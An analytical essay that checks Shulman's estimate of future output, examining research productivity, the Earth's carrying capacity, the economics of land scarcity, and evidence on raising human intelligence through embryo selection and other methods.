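Everyone in this debate agrees that American research spending rose a lot while productivity growth did not. They disagree about the cause, and the proposed causes would not all limit a larger research force in the same way.

The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, and a profession that grows this fast may have to take less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used earnings to estimate this effect. People who leave research for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are weaker than its average member. In their model, the average ability of American researchers was 49% lower in 2017 than in 1960, mainly because so many more people went to college.

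This fall in ability ends once the share of researchers stops rising, so it should not count as a permanent obstacle. Removing it makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times higher, which in effect raises γ from a third to about 0.6. The estimate depends heavily on a model of who chooses which career. The survey data on researchers' earnings cover only 1992 to 2017, so Ekerdt and Wu estimated the earlier figures from census data.

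Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge Bloom and colleagues more directly in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They think Bloom and colleagues inferred a shortage of ideas too quickly from slow growth, and they measured ideas separately from growth, by counting patents. Earlier work had found that patents per dollar of research were falling, and Fort and colleagues find the same for companies listed on the stock market. But when they linked patents to the census records of every American firm with employees, they found that patents per dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it got 4.8% more.

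The patents do not seem to have become less useful either. Firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, by 1.2 points in the late 1970s and 3.7 points in 2012–17. But the part of growth that firms shared regardless of their own patents weakened. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now learn less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

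Patents are an imperfect measure, since many valuable ideas are never patented and companies' reasons for patenting change. These results are also correlations within firms. Still, the results make it harder to treat β = 3 as a fact about nature. If the slowdown comes partly from ideas spreading less freely, helping them spread would let researchers produce more than Jones's formula implies.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that firms' returns on an extra dollar of research roughly doubled. They argue that growth stayed flat because rivals' research also became more effective, so new products go out of date sooner. One of their examples is VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, which appeared in 1979, soon faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead after Lotus released a better design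 in 1983. If much research goes into replacing products that other research has just produced, a company's return on its own research overstates what the economy gains. A much larger research force might make this worse.

The blog Nintil notes that the result for chips depends heavily on whether the calculation includes Intel, and asks whether Intel simply got worse at research. That would be a reason to distrust the 0.2 figure, but it wouldn't explain why growth per researcher fell across the whole economy.

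### Why population growth explains so little of American growth

If long-run growth comes only from population growth, one might expect population to account for most of the growth that has already happened. Jones finds that it accounts for only around 20% of American growth since 1950. Income per person grew by about 2% a year, which he divides as follows:

| Source | Percentage points per year |
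|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Over the twentieth century, average schooling rose by a little under a year per decade, and a year of schooling raises pay by 5–7%. The share of the population in work rose from about 55% to 62%, largely because more women took jobs. The third item is a rough allowance for falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let more people do the work they were best at.

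This is consistent with the theory because every source except population growth has a ceiling. Years of schooling cannot exceed a lifetime, and the share of people who work or do research cannot exceed 100%. Each of these changes therefore has only a level effect, but a series of level effects can look like steady growth for decades. Steady growth since 1950 needed repeated increases in the research share because, with β near 3, the boost from a single increase fades quickly. Jones calculates that if growth jumps from 1% to 2%, half the extra growth is gone in 14 years.

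The split between the last two items in the table is less certain than the other figures. Jones assumes that γ is a third and that the labour force grew by 1% a year, which gives 0.33 points for population growth, and he attributes the rest of the growth in ideas to the rising research share. With a higher γ, population growth would account for more. Jones cites two studies of migrants settling in particular regions that found higher values. European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 gave an estimate of 0.7 to 1.3, and the settlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War gave 0.89. At 0.89, population growth would account for nearly half of American growth. Jones suspects that these estimates are too high for a whole economy, because some of a region's gain may come at the expense of other regions.

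By Jones's figures, growth will fall to only 0.3% a year when the other sources run out. Research employment is already growing more slowly. In the United States, it grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. But the share of people who work as researchers is still far below its limit, at fewer than 10 million worldwide, or one or two in every thousand. Jones thinks their number could rise threefold or sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. With γ at a third, that would eventually raise income per person by 44% or 91%.

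If the number of researchers keeps shrinking, technology approaches a fixed limit. Suppose β is 3, technology is improving by 1% a year today, and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. Jones's formula then gives a final level of technology only 59% above today's. Given the birth rates that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report, such a decline is more likely than a 124-fold increase in research effort.

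### What 124 times the effort would do

With λ = σ = 1 and β = 3, multiplying research effort by 124 raises income per person in the long run by the cube root of 124, which is almost exactly five. To see how fast this happens, suppose the larger research force arrives all at once and then stays constant. Let technology today equal 1, let g be its present growth rate and let m be the multiple of research effort. In Jones's equation A^β then rises by the same amount, βgm, every year, so:

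A(t) = (1 + β g m t)^(1/β)

Jones takes 1% a year as a rough figure for g. With m = 124, technology is 4.8 times today's level after 30 years and 7.2 times after 100. If research effort stayed at today's level, technology would be 1.2 times today's level after 30 years and 1.6 times after 100. Most of the advantage comes early. Technology more than triples in the first decade, but its growth slows to 1.1% a year by year 30, about the same as now, and to 0.3% by year 100.

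The speed of the first decade is unrealistic, since nobody can assemble and equip such a workforce overnight. But if λ is 1, a slower build-up only delays the result, because technology depends on the total researcher-years worked, just as it depended on total person-years in Kremer's equation. If λ is 0.5, however, researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that ten times as many of them working for a tenth of the time accomplish only about a third as much.

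Replacing m with m^λ adds duplication to the formula. At λ = 0.5, 124 times the researchers count as 11 times the effort. The value 0.5 is an illustration, though it is close to what the firms Fort and colleagues studied achieved, which was 4.8% more patents for 10% more spending. That result is for one firm spending more, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the whole world did. The table gives technology as a multiple of today's level. With σ = 1, income per person rises by the same factor. The last column compares the larger research force with today's in the very long run.

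| β | λ | Today's effort, 30 years | Today's effort, 100 years | 124 times the effort, 30 years | 124 times the effort, 100 years | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 43,000 | 11 million | 29 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 13 | 350 | 170,000 |

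The second row probably overstates the harm from duplication, because it lowers λ but keeps a β that Bloom and colleagues estimated assuming no duplication. The third row keeps the ratio of β to λ at three, as American history suggests, and the eventual gain is again fivefold but takes longer to arrive.

The rows with β = 0.2 assume the whole economy is as easy to improve as computer chips, which history rules out. US research effort grew by 4.3% a year, so with β that low, growth would have been heading for more than 20% a year.

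An error in the multiple of research effort matters much less than an error in γ. If higher salaries mean Shulman's budget pays for only 62 times as many researchers, people become four times richer in the long run instead of five times, and even with the low figure of 18 times as many, they become 2.6 times richer. But if Ekerdt and Wu are right that γ is about 0.6, 124 times the research effort makes people almost 20 times richer, and with the German estimate of 0.89, it makes them 73 times richer.

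Shulman assumed that technology was frozen, so these gains come on top of his figure for output. His inputs gave about 55 times the output of 2011. If the freeze then ended and β were 3, a century of work by 62 to 124 times as many researchers would raise that to between 300 and 400 times, provided they had the laboratories and materials they needed. If Malthusian growth also continued, some or all of the gain would go to feeding a larger population instead of making each person richer.

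## How many people the Earth could support

Shulman's calculation requires a population of 56 billion, almost seven times as many people as are alive today. Published estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity range from less than one billion to trillions. They differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about diet, crop yields, energy sources, living standards and how much damage to nature is acceptable.

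Joel Cohen, in *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*, reviews 66 estimates he collected for a 1995 book. In the oldest, from 1679, the Dutch microscope maker Antoni van Leeuwenhoek calculated that the Earth would hold 13.4 billion people if all its land were as crowded as Holland. Half of the estimates lie between 4 and 16 billion, but the spread has widened over time. Cohen thinks some authors had political reasons for their numbers, giving high ones to show that population growth is harmless or low ones to show that the world is already too full. In 2004 Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld reviewed 94 estimates and found a median of 7.7 billion. With current technology, the range was 650 million to 98 billion.

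A median of these numbers means little, because the people who made them were answering different questions. Cohen lists 11 things to settle before making an estimate, including how equal people will be and how far ahead to look. He says that if the Earth could support only one billion people during an ice age, a sustainable population might mean one billion at all times, or eight billion now and one billion later. He concludes that carrying capacity has "questionable scientific content". Shulman asks a narrower question than most, since he holds technology fixed and lets population grow until food runs short.

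### Footprints, sunlight and floating cities

The lowest figures come from asking how many people could live without using up nature faster than it renews itself. An ecological footprint is the area of land and sea needed to renew what people use and absorb their waste. Humanity's footprint is now 1.7 Earths. In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) set a target of half an Earth. At today's consumption per person, meeting it would mean dividing the population by 3.4, to 2.35 billion. The same calculation gives 4.7 billion for a target of one Earth. In their *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’* (2026), they concede that "sustainable" cannot be free of value judgements.

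Goff, in *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, repeats an older criticism that the footprint exceeds one Earth mostly because forests cannot absorb all the carbon dioxide people emit. If so, the footprint largely measures fossil fuel use, whereas Shulman's world runs on renewable energy. Goff also describes an estimate by Lianos and Pseiridis that accounts for income. They put the sustainable population at 3.1 billion with an average income of $11,000, and they treat a 1.88% rise in income per person as equivalent to a 1% rise in population. Raising incomes 3.4-fold, as Shulman does to reach the Swedish level, would then cut their figure to about 1.6 billion.

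Bradshaw and colleagues' second method uses only population figures. From 1800 to 1949 the growth rate rose with population, and since 1962 it has fallen as population has risen. They extend the falling line to zero growth and get a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people, some time between 2067 and 2076. Haubrock objected that the demographic transition explains the slowdown. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that crowding can also act indirectly, for example through the cost of raising children, and that fertility does not simply follow income. They point to Kerala, in India, where fertility fell below replacement while incomes were still modest. But they attribute that fall to education, health services and greater power for women, none of which is a shortage of food or land. The projection may be right about when growth will end, but it is poor evidence of how many people farmers could feed.

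Much higher numbers come from treating the planet as one large farm. C. T. de Wit did this in 1967, and Franck, von Bloh and colleagues (2011), in *Harvesting the sun*, did it again with newer crop models. Both calculated how much food sunlight could produce on the available land and divided it by what one person eats, around 2,700 or 2,800 kilocalories a day. Goff gives their results, in billions of people:

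| Use of land | De Wit | Franck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As much food as possible | 1,022 | 282 |
| Rainforests and northern forests left standing | | 150 |
| Pasture kept for animals | | 96 |
| 750 m² per person for everything except farming | 146 | 89 |
| 1,500 m² per person for everything except farming | 79 | 54 |

De Wit's estimate falls from a trillion to 146 billion just because each person gets an area about the size of three tennis courts for housing, roads and work. The last figure, 54 billion, is close to Shulman's, but it includes no livestock or protection for forests, and Franck and colleagues leave out limits on fresh water and plant nutrients. A later model by Binder and colleagues included water and nutrients. According to Wikenigma's *human population limits*, they found that the Earth could support more than 200 billion people with technology that already works,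 and tens of trillions with ideal technology. Goff notes that they set nothing aside for other species that an ecosystem might need.

Marchetti (1979) argued in *10^12* that a trillion people could live well on Earth indefinitely, with almost no farmland. Two thirds of them would live in floating cities and the rest on land, at about five times the density of the Netherlands. Cities would cover a tenth of the globe and leave the rest wild. Microbes would make protein and fat from hydrogen produced with nuclear power. A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food, which would take 500 watts of primary energy to produce after losses. That is a twentieth of the 10 kilowatts Marchetti allowed each person, a budget he based on how much heat the planet could get rid of. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where he worked, had published a version of the paper as *On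 10^12* (1978).

Marchetti called his figure of one trillion people "intentionally unrealistic". He described only the finished world, in which people earn around $100,000 a year in 1977 dollars, and not the cost of reaching it. But his case shows that farmland limits population only while food comes from farms. Shulman cannot assume other sources of food, because he counts only methods that farmers could adopt now. At the high end of the range, Rubinger's self-published book *Human Carrying Capacity of the Earth* gets 510 trillion people by filling a shell one kilometre thick around the whole planet. *Environmental thermodynamic limitations on global human population*, by Badescu and Cathcart, puts the limit set by heat at 300 to 1,700 trillion.

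### Checking the 56 billion

Shulman estimated that the Earth could support 56 billion people with less meat and biofuel, less waste, more cropland and much higher yields. Each step can now be checked against farm data.

The world's croplands produced enough calories in 2020 to feed 14.5 billion people if people ate all of them, according to Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today’s cropland. Why aren’t we?*. People eat 45 of every 100 calories directly. Animals eat another 40 and return only 5 as meat, milk and eggs, and the last 15 go to biofuels and other products. Using all crops as food would therefore double the food supply, but it would not make a good diet, and Project Drawdown calls it foolish to expect people to eat all of those crops. The use of crops for feed and biofuel is also growing. Farmers fed 31% more crop calories to animals in 2020 than in 2010, and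 Down To Earth's *Biofuel demand to consume 27% of global cereals by 2034* reports a forecast that biofuels and industry will use more than a quarter of the world's cereals within a decade.

The 14.5 billion figure makes no allowance for wasted food, so cutting waste would not raise it. About a third of all food goes uneaten, and if that continued, the same harvest would feed fewer than 10 billion people.

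Raising yields could add more. *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), compares actual yields with what each place could produce under good management. Between 2001 and 2020, cereals averaged slightly more than half of the attainable yield, roots and tubers about half, and oil crops over 65%. Closing these gaps completely would at most double the harvest, enough to feed 29 billion people. No region has closed the gap for cereals. Europe comes closest, at almost three quarters of the attainable yield, while Oceania, which includes Shulman's example of Australia, gets about two thirds. If the world's cereal yields rose to Europe's share of the attainable yield, and all other crops gained by the same proportion, there would be food for about 21 billion. Both totals are slightly too high because yields in 2020 were already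 above the average for the two decades.

Water shortages may prevent some of this gain. Irrigated land yields 76% more than rainfed land on average, but agriculture already accounts for 72% of the fresh water people withdraw. About 1.2 billion people live in farming areas with severe water constraints. In a separate report, FAO (2025) estimates that 1.7 billion people live where land degradation is reducing yields.

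Farmers now crop 1.6 billion hectares. FAO counts about 4 billion hectares of prime and good land, but roughly a billion are already under crops, and large parts of the rest are forest or pasture. It considers only 160 million hectares of grassland potentially available, which would increase cropland by 10%. If all of this cropland reached attainable yields, it could support 32 billion people.

To feed 56 billion people at attainable yields, farmers would need 3.1 billion hectares, almost twice the present area. They would have to plough up nearly half of the good land they do not yet crop. If yields only matched Europe's performance, farmers would need 4.3 billion hectares, or roughly all the prime and good land.

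Better crops could take the place of this extra land, and Shulman did count ordinary selective breeding as an existing technique. Between 1964 and 2023, cereal output rose by 213% on just 10% more land, so yields nearly tripled. Farmers also used more than four times as much fertiliser per hectare and more than doubled the irrigated area. Population Connection's *What Is the Carrying Capacity of Earth?* quotes the biologist Edward O. Wilson's estimate that the land could feed ten billion vegetarians. He assumed a harvest of two billion tons of grain, and farmers already grow more than that. If breeders raised attainable yields by another 75%, the 32 billion would become 56 billion without clearing any forests. This could happen within a century, but the freeze is supposed to rule out that kind of technical progress.

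With today's crops and most forests left standing, 20 to 30 billion people is a more reasonable estimate than 56 billion. That is three to four times the population of 2011, and nearly everyone would have to eat a plant-based diet.

### A full Earth and Swedish incomes

Shulman multiplies population by eight and keeps income per person at the Swedish level. But in Kremer's equation, Y = A p^α T^(1−α), income per person falls as population grows if technology and land are fixed. If land's share of output (1−α) is a third, eight times as many people would each earn half as much, so output would rise only fourfold. If the share is a tenth, income per person would fall by 19% and output would rise 6.5-fold.

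Assigning a third of income to land fits a farming society better than a modern one. FAO estimates that extreme weather does $123 billion of damage to farming each year, or 5% of the sector's output, which implies a yearly output of about $2.5 trillion. That is 2% of the world output that the IMF projects for 2026 at market exchange rates. Even if the true figure is twice as high, landowners receive only part of it, so farmland probably earns 1% or 2% of the world's income. City land and mineral deposits earn more, and a tenth is a rough estimate for all three together.

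Land's share is this low because food is cheap. Kremer's equation keeps the share constant however scarce land becomes, which makes it unreliable for a crowded world. What matters is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In Kremer's equation it is 1. If it is below 1, a scarce input takes a growing share of income, and this is likely for food, because hungry people will give up almost anything else to buy it. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a land share that starts at s, eight times as many people on the same land multiply output by:

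1/(s + (1−s)/8)

The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but it makes a large difference:

| Land's share at the start | Elasticity | Output | Income per person | Land's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | 4.0 times | −50% | 33% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 2.4 times | −70% | 80% |
| 10% | 1 | 6.5 times | −19% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.7 times | −41% | 47% |
| 2% | 1 | 7.7 times | −4% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 7.0 times | −12% | 14% |

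If land initially earns a tenth of income and the elasticity is 0.5, almost half of all income eventually goes to rent. If a small group owns the land, everyone else's income falls by about two thirds. Unused capacity in farming would soften this at first, since farmers could respond to higher prices with methods they already know. Once they had used up that capacity, each additional billion people would cost more to feed.

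High incomes also make it harder to give up meat. People eat 84% of India's crop calories directly, compared with 23% in the United States. A calorie of chicken or pork takes eight to ten calories of feed, and a calorie of beef takes 33. Shulman's first step works only if grain becomes so expensive that families with Swedish incomes stop buying meat.

Malthusian growth makes the problem worse because population keeps growing until income falls to ȳ, Kremer's replacement level. For most of history that was close to subsistence, or about $400 a year in Roodman's figures. If we ignore the difference between his dollars and Shulman's, 56 billion people at $400 each would produce $22 trillion, about a quarter of world output in 2011. Spending the same share of that on research as Sweden does would come to $0.8 trillion, less than the world spent on research in 2009. Shulman can combine Malthusian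 growth with Swedish incomes only if ȳ is as high as a Swedish income.

### Selection and new technology

Shulman suggests that ȳ might be that high because only high earners could afford to feed a family. But this kind of competition favors people who turn income into surviving children, who aren't necessarily those who earn the most. A couple who spend everything they have on six children will have more descendants than a richer couple who have two and spend money on travel. And if a family spends most of a Swedish income on food, it has little left to pay for research.

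Much of the money they spend on food becomes rent, though, and landowners, or a government that taxes them, could use it to pay for research. Low wages would also make researchers cheaper. In the case where income per person falls by 41%, total output still rises 4.7-fold, so the same share of output would pay for 4.7 times as much research. But it is doubtful that anyone would fund this research while technology stays frozen, because it would give a country no advantage over its rivals.

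Shulman has a better reply if he drops the freeze, which he called unrealistic anyway. Kremer's equation then gives:

growth of income per person = growth of A − (1−α) × growth of p

For incomes to hold steady while population rises eightfold, technology has to double if land's share is a third, or improve by 23% if it is a tenth. Even at 2.1% a year, the fastest rate on record, the population would take a century to grow that much. Jones's equation with β = 3 gave a 60% improvement in technology over a century with research effort held at today's level, and a growing population would supply more researchers. So incomes could rise while the Earth filled up, at least if land's share stayed near a tenth.

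In the long run, the result depends on how γ compares with land's share. If the share of people in research stays the same, Jones's model makes technology proportional to p^γ, and crowding divides income by p^(1−α). Together:

income per person ∝ p^(γ − (1−α))

If γ and land's share are both a third, the two effects cancel out, and a larger population is neither richer nor poorer per person. If land's share is instead a tenth, a population eight times as large is 62% richer per person. But if scarcity pushes land's share above γ, each further increase in population makes people poorer, even counting the ideas the additional people contribute.

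If population keeps growing until it has absorbed every gain from new technology, the technology only postpones the Malthusian outcome. Low birth rates in rich countries prevent this at present, but they also keep the population from reaching the maximum the Earth could support.

If Shulman's calculation used 30 billion people instead of 56 billion, and income per person fell as it would with land's share of income constant at a tenth, output would be about 25 times the 2011 level instead of 55 times. Research spending would be 57 times the 2011 level instead of 124 times. Both lower figures still assume that enhancement doubles income.

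## What raising mental ability could add

The last factor in Shulman's estimate is the doubling of income he expected from enhancement. Geneticists have since published enough numbers to check it. But many people who hope for enhancement care less about average income than about the number of exceptionally able people, which changes greatly with small changes in average ability.

### The upper tail

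On a normal curve, one person in 10,000 is more than 3.72 standard deviations above the average. If the average rises by one standard deviation and the spread stays the same, that old mark is only 2.72 standard deviations above the new average. Write Q(z) for the share of people more than z standard deviations above the average. The number of people above the old mark then rises by a factor of:

Q(2.72)/Q(3.72) = 0.00327/0.0001 ≈ 33

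Eight times as many people with today's average ability gives only eight times as many above the mark. Together, the two changes give about 8 × 33, or roughly 260 times as many. Today's 800,000 people with an IQ above 156 would become about 210 million. The multiple is larger for a higher mark and smaller for a lower one:

| Change | Above today's 1-in-100 mark | Above today's 1-in-10,000 mark | Above today's one-in-a-million mark |
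|---|---|---|---|
| Average up 3 points | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Average up 6 points | 2.7 times | 4.5 times | 6.7 times |
| Average up 15 points | 9 times | 33 times | 87 times |
| Average up 15 points, 8 times the people | 74 times | 260 times | 700 times |

These figures assume that the whole curve moves up without changing shape. A programme that mostly helps children who would otherwise do badly raises the average but narrows the spread. If the average rises by 15 points while the standard deviation falls from 15 to 14, the figure of 33 falls to 18.

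The figures also assume that the normal curve holds at the extremes, which is hard to check. IQ scores follow that curve because test makers scale them to fit it, using samples of a few thousand people. A sample of that size usually includes nobody at the 1-in-10,000 level, which corresponds to a score of 156, so scores that high are extrapolations.

Higher scores seem to go with more useful ability even near the top. *SRG 4*, the reading-group guide to an earlier part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, mentions a study of students in the top 1% for quantitative ability, in which scores still predicted differences in their later careers. But the history of test scores is a reason not to apply the arithmetic too literally. Average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect). Five decades of that equal one standard deviation, so the number of people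 above the old 1-in-10,000 mark should have risen 33-fold even without population growth. Nobody noticed a large increase in geniuses, and growth per American researcher fell steeply over the same century. Harder problems may have hidden some of the benefit. More likely, much of the rise was in skills that help with tests, or came from people well below the top.

### Schooling, nutrition and drugs

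In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. He listed many ways to increase it, including ordinary ones such as infant nutrition, sleep, cleaner air and spreadsheets, and others that were still proposals, such as genetic engineering.

The ordinary methods have probably done the most so far. Participants in the discussion under *SRG 4* estimated that giving iodine to people who lack it adds 3 to 4 IQ points. Lead harms children's brains, and one participant's rough calculation suggests that American teenagers may have gained 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, as the average level in their blood fell from about 10 to 2 micrograms per decilitre. Later reductions made little difference because so little lead was left. These are forum estimates,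 but they illustrate how such gains end once the harm is gone.

Schooling also has a ceiling, though ten more years at 5% each would make a worker 63% more productive. Billions of people could still benefit from more schooling and better nutrition, but Shulman has already counted most of this gain. He raises every country to Swedish income, and Sweden is rich partly because its people are healthy and well educated. His last factor, enhancement, must therefore come from methods that would also make Swedes more productive, or the same gain would be counted twice.

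Drugs might do that, but nobody has found one that raises the general ability of healthy adults by much. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, told the guide's author that he would not be surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, added 3 points in normal people. This surprised the author, but it is a guess about what a good trial might find. Bostrom doubted that drugs would achieve much, and according to the guide, quite a few once looked promising but then got little further study.

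### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell embryo selection. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each and calculates a polygenic score. The score adds up the effects of many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in large studies. The couple implants the embryo with the highest score.

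The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and on how well the score predicts IQ. Let r² be the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the general population. Brothers and sisters have about half the genetic variation of the population, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(r²/2) points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives:

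gain from ten embryos = 1.54 × 15 × √(r²/2)

For five embryos, 1.16 replaces 1.54. Most of the disagreement between published estimates is about r².

In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom made one of the best-known estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes their simulation of ten million couples, in which embryos' IQs varied with a standard deviation of 7.5 points and the best of ten embryos was 11.5 points above a random one. In the formula, a standard deviation of 7.5 points means that the score explains half of all variation in IQ. The blogger acknowledged that nobody could yet predict IQ that accurately, because scientists had not identified the relevant genes, but expected this to change within five to ten years.

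In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) applied an existing score to simulated embryos, which they created by randomly pairing the DNA of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests. The score explained only 4.3% of the variation in the men's results. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5. Even 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. A better score would help more, but one that explained four times as much of the variation would only double the gain.

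An average gain is also no guarantee for any one family. Karavani and colleagues calculated the result for a couple of average intelligence who used a better score, explaining 15% of the variation, to choose among ten embryos. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, but about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The researchers could test the method on real people only for height, in 28 large families with grown children. According to the Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

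In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimates that such a score could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ. The figure comes from a large study of siblings. Siblings share ancestry and a home, so comparing them removes influences that make a score look better than it is. At that limit, the best of ten embryos would gain 6 IQ points. For comparison, the same person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* has a higher ceiling of 33%, which would give a gain of 9 points. Branwen would raise the ceiling to 44% if researchers used better intelligence tests, because a short, noisy test makes any genetic score look worse.

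Companies now advertise gains near or above Gusev's ceiling. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits including intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but notes that this does not prove a real benefit. If 14.3 points is the gap between the highest and lowest embryo, the best one would be about 7 points above average, and the score would have to explain around 19% of the variation.

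| Estimate | Variation explained | Gain from five embryos (points) | Gain from ten embryos (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Gusev, upper limit | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, if 14.3 is the full range | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Branwen, upper limit | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The gains in the table come from the formula, which is why the first row is slightly higher than the simulated results.

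The company Herasight sells an IQ predictor called CogPGT and has screened hundreds of embryos for private customers, according to Eurofertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026). The same page cites the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's 2025 judgement that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, says that professional organisations call the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, and that scientists disagree about it. None of the children born from screened embryos have grown up yet, so any gains in IQ are still predictions.

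Several problems would reduce the gain. The Carmi Lab notes that older women produce fewer viable embryos, that not every embryo leads to a birth, and that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Parents who also select for health will get a smaller gain in IQ. Selecting for IQ may also raise the risk of anorexia and autism, since variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to those conditions. Gusev points to a large study in which variants linked to higher IQ in children who inherited them tended to be linked to lower IQ in children whose parents carried them but did not pass them on. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and Gusev suspects that unknown biases are distorting the scores.

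Very few people would benefit at first. If one child in fifty came from IVF and all of those children gained 6 IQ points, the number of people above the 1-in-10,000 mark would rise by only 7%. Even if every couple in the world used embryo selection from 2027 on, the first selected children would start research careers around 2050, and the last unselected researchers would retire around 2090. If each generation passed on its gain in full, raising the average by one standard deviation would take about 75 years at 6 points a generation, or 150 years at 3 points.

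### Faster methods that do not exist yet

In 2009, Shulman proposed iterated embryo selection as a way around the slow generations, and he developed the idea with Bostrom in 2014. A laboratory picks the best embryos, turns their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combines these into new embryos and repeats the process. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes a passage in which producing mature eggs and sperm takes six months or less per round. If every round gained 11.5 points, five rounds would add nearly 60 points in under three years. Later rounds would gain less as the useful variation ran out, and the babies would still need 25 years to grow up.

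*Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in an effective altruism wiki, says the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and that the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom thought parents might dislike having children who are less closely related to them. Avoiding inbreeding would also require either many donors or giving up some of the selection for intelligence. The genetic scores used to select embryos may also fail, because researchers calibrate them on ordinary people but would apply them to combinations of variants that no living person has.

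Gene editing would change embryos directly instead of choosing among them. Scientists have already edited human embryos that were carried to birth, though not to raise intelligence. The variants that affect IQ are spread across the genome and each has a tiny effect, so a large gain would take very many accurate edits. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, thinks the effect of embryo editing on the species as a whole remains unclear.

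Brain implants are attractive because they work on adults. They already relieve Parkinson's disease and let some paralysed people communicate and control robot arms. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that they would make healthy people much cleverer. Surgery is risky, eyes and fingers already move information in and out of the brain quite well, and the bottleneck is probably the thinking itself. Copying knowledge from one brain to another looks harder still, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

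### From test scores to output

Within a country, one more IQ point is typically associated with about 1% more pay. If pay measures what people produce, raising everyone's IQ by 6 points would increase output by about 6%, and doubling output would take about 70 points. Gusev's figures for education give a similar result. Choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment, using an ideal genetic score, gains about ten months of schooling. If each year of schooling raises pay by 5–7%, those ten months would raise it by 4–6%.

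Shulman reached a doubling because he considered every inherited trait that raises income, including intelligence. Suppose a person one standard deviation up the income scale earns 65% more than someone in the middle, and heritability is 0.5. A genome one standard deviation better than average then raises expected income by 42%, and one two standard deviations better doubles it. About one person in 40 already has a genome that good, so "could easily be doubled" fairly describes what would happen if everyone had genes like theirs. But nobody can reliably identify such embryos with existing scores. If the best available method is embryo selection at Gusev's ceiling, the last section's estimate of output falls from 25 times the 2011 level to about 13 times, and research spending falls from 57 times to about 30.

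Pay may overstate the gain to society because, as Shulman noted, some of the return to ability comes from beating other people to a job. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Some of the income advantage linked to genes probably also comes from traits such as height or assertiveness, which may win someone a promotion without adding much to the firm's output.

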